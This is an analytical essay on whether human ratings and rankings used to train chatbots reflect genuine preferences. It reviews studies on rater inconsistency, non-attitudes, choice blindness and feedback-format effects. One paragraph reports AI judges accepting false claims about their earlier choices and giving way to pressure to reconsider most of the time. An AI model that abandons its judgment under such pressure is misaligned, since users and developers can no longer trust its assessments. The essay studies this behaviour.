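In a 2026 study, annotators scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators was weak to moderate, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.33 for similarity of meaning to 0.61 for similarity of form. But when annotators rescored the same pair after a long delay, with the order of the responses reversed, no score changed by more than one point. This suggests that people can disagree with each other while being fairly consistent themselves. However, the study measured similarity rather than quality, and one point is a generous margin for consistency because a one-point difference in ratings often decides which response is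 the implied winner.

Between-person data can still show that format affects a group's answers. Suppose researchers assign people to formats at random, and 70 percent favour A in one format but only 40 percent in the other. Apart from sampling error, at least 30 percent of people would have answered differently in the other format. But the data can't identify those people or show whether they would also have changed their answers if asked again in the same format. Equal percentages wouldn't show that anyone is consistent, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

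### Whether an answer expresses a preference at all

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (ICML 2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that developers should check whether raters' answers express genuine preferences before combining them. If some answers express no preference, a better method of averaging or voting will not recover one. They sort answers into four categories. Non-attitudes come from people with no real view, and they argue that developers should exclude these or give them less weight. Constructed preferences carry some information but depend on what the question brought to mind. Measurement artifacts come from confusion or carelessness, which developers should address by improving the task. Genuine preferences are the only answers suitable for training as they stand.

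To apply the categories, the team searched PRISM, a dataset of chatbot responses that people scored on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
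| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues left out every repeated answer that stayed within 15 points. The classification also depends on their reading of the content. They called an answer a non-attitude largely because they could imagine no reasonable preference about the exchange, so unsurprisingly all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, ended up in that category. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores.

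Raters who give unstable scores may still compare responses consistently. Someone might not know whether "Hi there! How can I help you today?" deserves a 50 or a 100, yet reliably prefer it to an insult. The team studied repeated and reworded items but didn't switch raters from scoring to comparing, so we can't tell from its results how often this happens.

The reworded items come from the dataset in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7 percent of cases, the same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version.

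The averages for each pair of prompts help separate random from systematic differences. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so one wording seemed more harmful to the group. Two questions about security research averaged 48.2 and 49.3, although 22 percent of people scored them more than 30 points apart. Those individual differences had no common direction, as random error or a lack of opinion would predict. The reactor result fits the idea that raters construct their preferences as they answer, but the wordings differed, and raters may have seen a real difference between them.

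### How many harm labels changed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts, but the figure appears to be lower based on the counts in their appendix. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm score was above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 percent. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. They appear to have added the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 percent.

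The team measured inconsistency by comparing how much each person's scores varied across prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. Someone who carefully separates harmless questions about privacy from dangerous ones would look inconsistent on this measure. The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average, which may mean that they drew more distinctions, not that they had weaker views.

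Labels near the threshold change easily, and PluriHarms contains many borderline prompts by design, with a target of 64 percent from the middle three of eleven harm levels. To show that inconsistency matters, researchers would need to compare these label changes with those that result from using random halves of the raters.

### Could a better noise model absorb the problem?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four categories need different treatment, and that a single scale of noisiness would obscure this. They are responding to the objection that existing methods can already handle unreliable answers, since a reward model can include terms for each rater's reliability and each item's difficulty, and more terms if the data require them. They add that the inconsistent raters leaned towards lower harm scores, whereas errors in standard noise models fall evenly on both sides.

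A model of the feedback could include a term for each rater's leniency, which would capture a permissive lean, and could give accuracy and polish different weights in each format. But even if the model fit both the ratings and the rankings well, the developer could not tell from that fit which format's weights the chatbot should learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a person chooses A in 75 percent of contexts, training on a weak preference for A can be reasonable. That works when the contexts are a fair sample, but two feedback formats picked by a developer are not one.

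### Choices that raters did not make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone else changes their answer. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some of the choices, a new page showed the response they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice in writing. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, under a heading that identified it as their choice. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch "choice blindness."

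Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 switches, so 91 percent went undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Wu concludes that the context of the question shapes the preferences developers collect.

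The written justifications complicate that conclusion. In 69 cases (34.5 percent), participants gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In 42 cases they described the response on the screen, and in 71 their reasons were too general to trace to either. The reasons thus matched the original choice in 62 percent of the 111 undetected switches with traceable reasons. Many participants apparently either kept their original reasons without noticing the switch, or noticed it and didn't mention it.

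Participants may miss a switch and still have a stable preference. The page displayed only one response and gave them little reason to distrust it. Someone may forget the wording of a text they read moments earlier and still choose it again if shown both options. Wu did not have participants repeat their choices and lists that test as future work. Earlier experiments with photographs of faces, which Wu cites, found that false choices influenced later ones. A similar result for chatbot responses would be much better evidence that raters construct their preferences when asked.

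Wu also told fifteen AI judges, calmly and falsely, that they had chosen the other response. Nine accepted the claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1 to 33 percent of the time. The judges could reread their earlier answers, so detecting the falsehood didn't require a stable preference. When Wu removed the judges' written reasoning, leaving only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Judges gave way more often to open pressure than to false attribution. When Wu correctly stated a judge's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median judge gave way 91.4 percent of the time.

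In a third experiment, Wu trained reward models after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some pairs. Swapping a random 10 percent lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. When Wu swapped the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the model changed its preference on 40 percent of test pairs, compared with 23 percent after swapping the pairs with the largest gaps. Random error would reverse at most about half of the close pairs, so swapping all of them resembles a feedback format that systematically reverses close decisions.

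### Feedback as votes

Some researchers treat raters as voters and look for a fair way to combine their answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes the usual setup, in which a finite number of people have tastes and values that inform the choice between a set of alternatives. The problem is how to turn their preferences into a group decision. If people express different preferences when they rate responses than when they rank them, whoever chose the format has influenced that decision before any answers are combined.

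Suppose every rater gives response B a higher rating than response A but chooses A when comparing the two directly. Any rule for combining raters' judgements that respects unanimity must then pick B from the ratings and A from the comparisons, so a fairer rule can't remove the conflict. In this case, the choice between using ratings and using comparisons determines which response wins.

The feedback format also limits what raters can express. If raters only choose the better response to each prompt, they cannot indicate how much each prompt matters, which is the information missing from Whitfill and Slocum's example of the medical and poetry prompts.

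How often the choice between ratings and rankings matters depends on what the feedback is used for. When developers compare whole systems, the differences between formats can go in both directions and largely cancel over many texts, as they did for the translation systems. If one format consistently led raters to favor a particular quality, the differences would not cancel, and a reward model could learn to favor that quality from every example.

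A defender of voting can reply that an election only needs voters to give stable answers to the question on the ballot. On this view, voters don't need to have a hidden preference, and their answers don't need to match what they would have written on a different form. *LLMAdBench* (2026), in which annotators compared ways of placing advertisements in chatbot responses, offers some support. When the team repeatedly split the data into random halves, the two halves gave nearly the same group preferences, with a reliability of 0.975 when the responses carried an advertising label and 0.966 when they did not.

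Total votes can be stable even when individual raters' choices are not. If 1,000 people each pick A with a probability of 60 percent, A will get about 600 votes and win practically every time, yet each person would repeat their own choice only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The split halves also came from the same interface, so any layout bias towards one placement would affect both halves and make the result look more reliable. High split-half reliability shows that a new sample of people would probably give the same result on the same form, but not that the result would hold with a new wording or format.

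The reply also requires a specific question, and "which response is better?" may not be specific enough. Without a definition of "quality", the Birmingham students could answer a slightly different question in each format. A developer could instead ask which response contains fewer factual errors, or which the rater would rather receive. If the question is that clear and raters give the same answer when asked again, the voting model works, and the result is a fair count of their answers. But the count doesn't justify calling the winner "the response people prefer" if the other response would win on another reasonable ballot.

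*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if interacting with a system helps form people's preferences, then satisfying the preferences they express doesn't show whether the system respects them or has shaped what they want. Changing a feedback form influences people less than months of conversation with a chatbot, but the developer controls both.

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that designers of environmental surveys should help people build a defensible judgment rather than try to uncover an existing one. If raters also construct their preferences as they answer, chatbot feedback could follow the same approach by having them check the facts and state what matters to them before they see either response. The intended use could then guide the choice of format. Someone who asks for a bedtime story will read only one response, which favours separate ratings. For medical advice,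 a side-by-side comparison may be better because the second response can expose an error that a patient would miss when reading the first alone.
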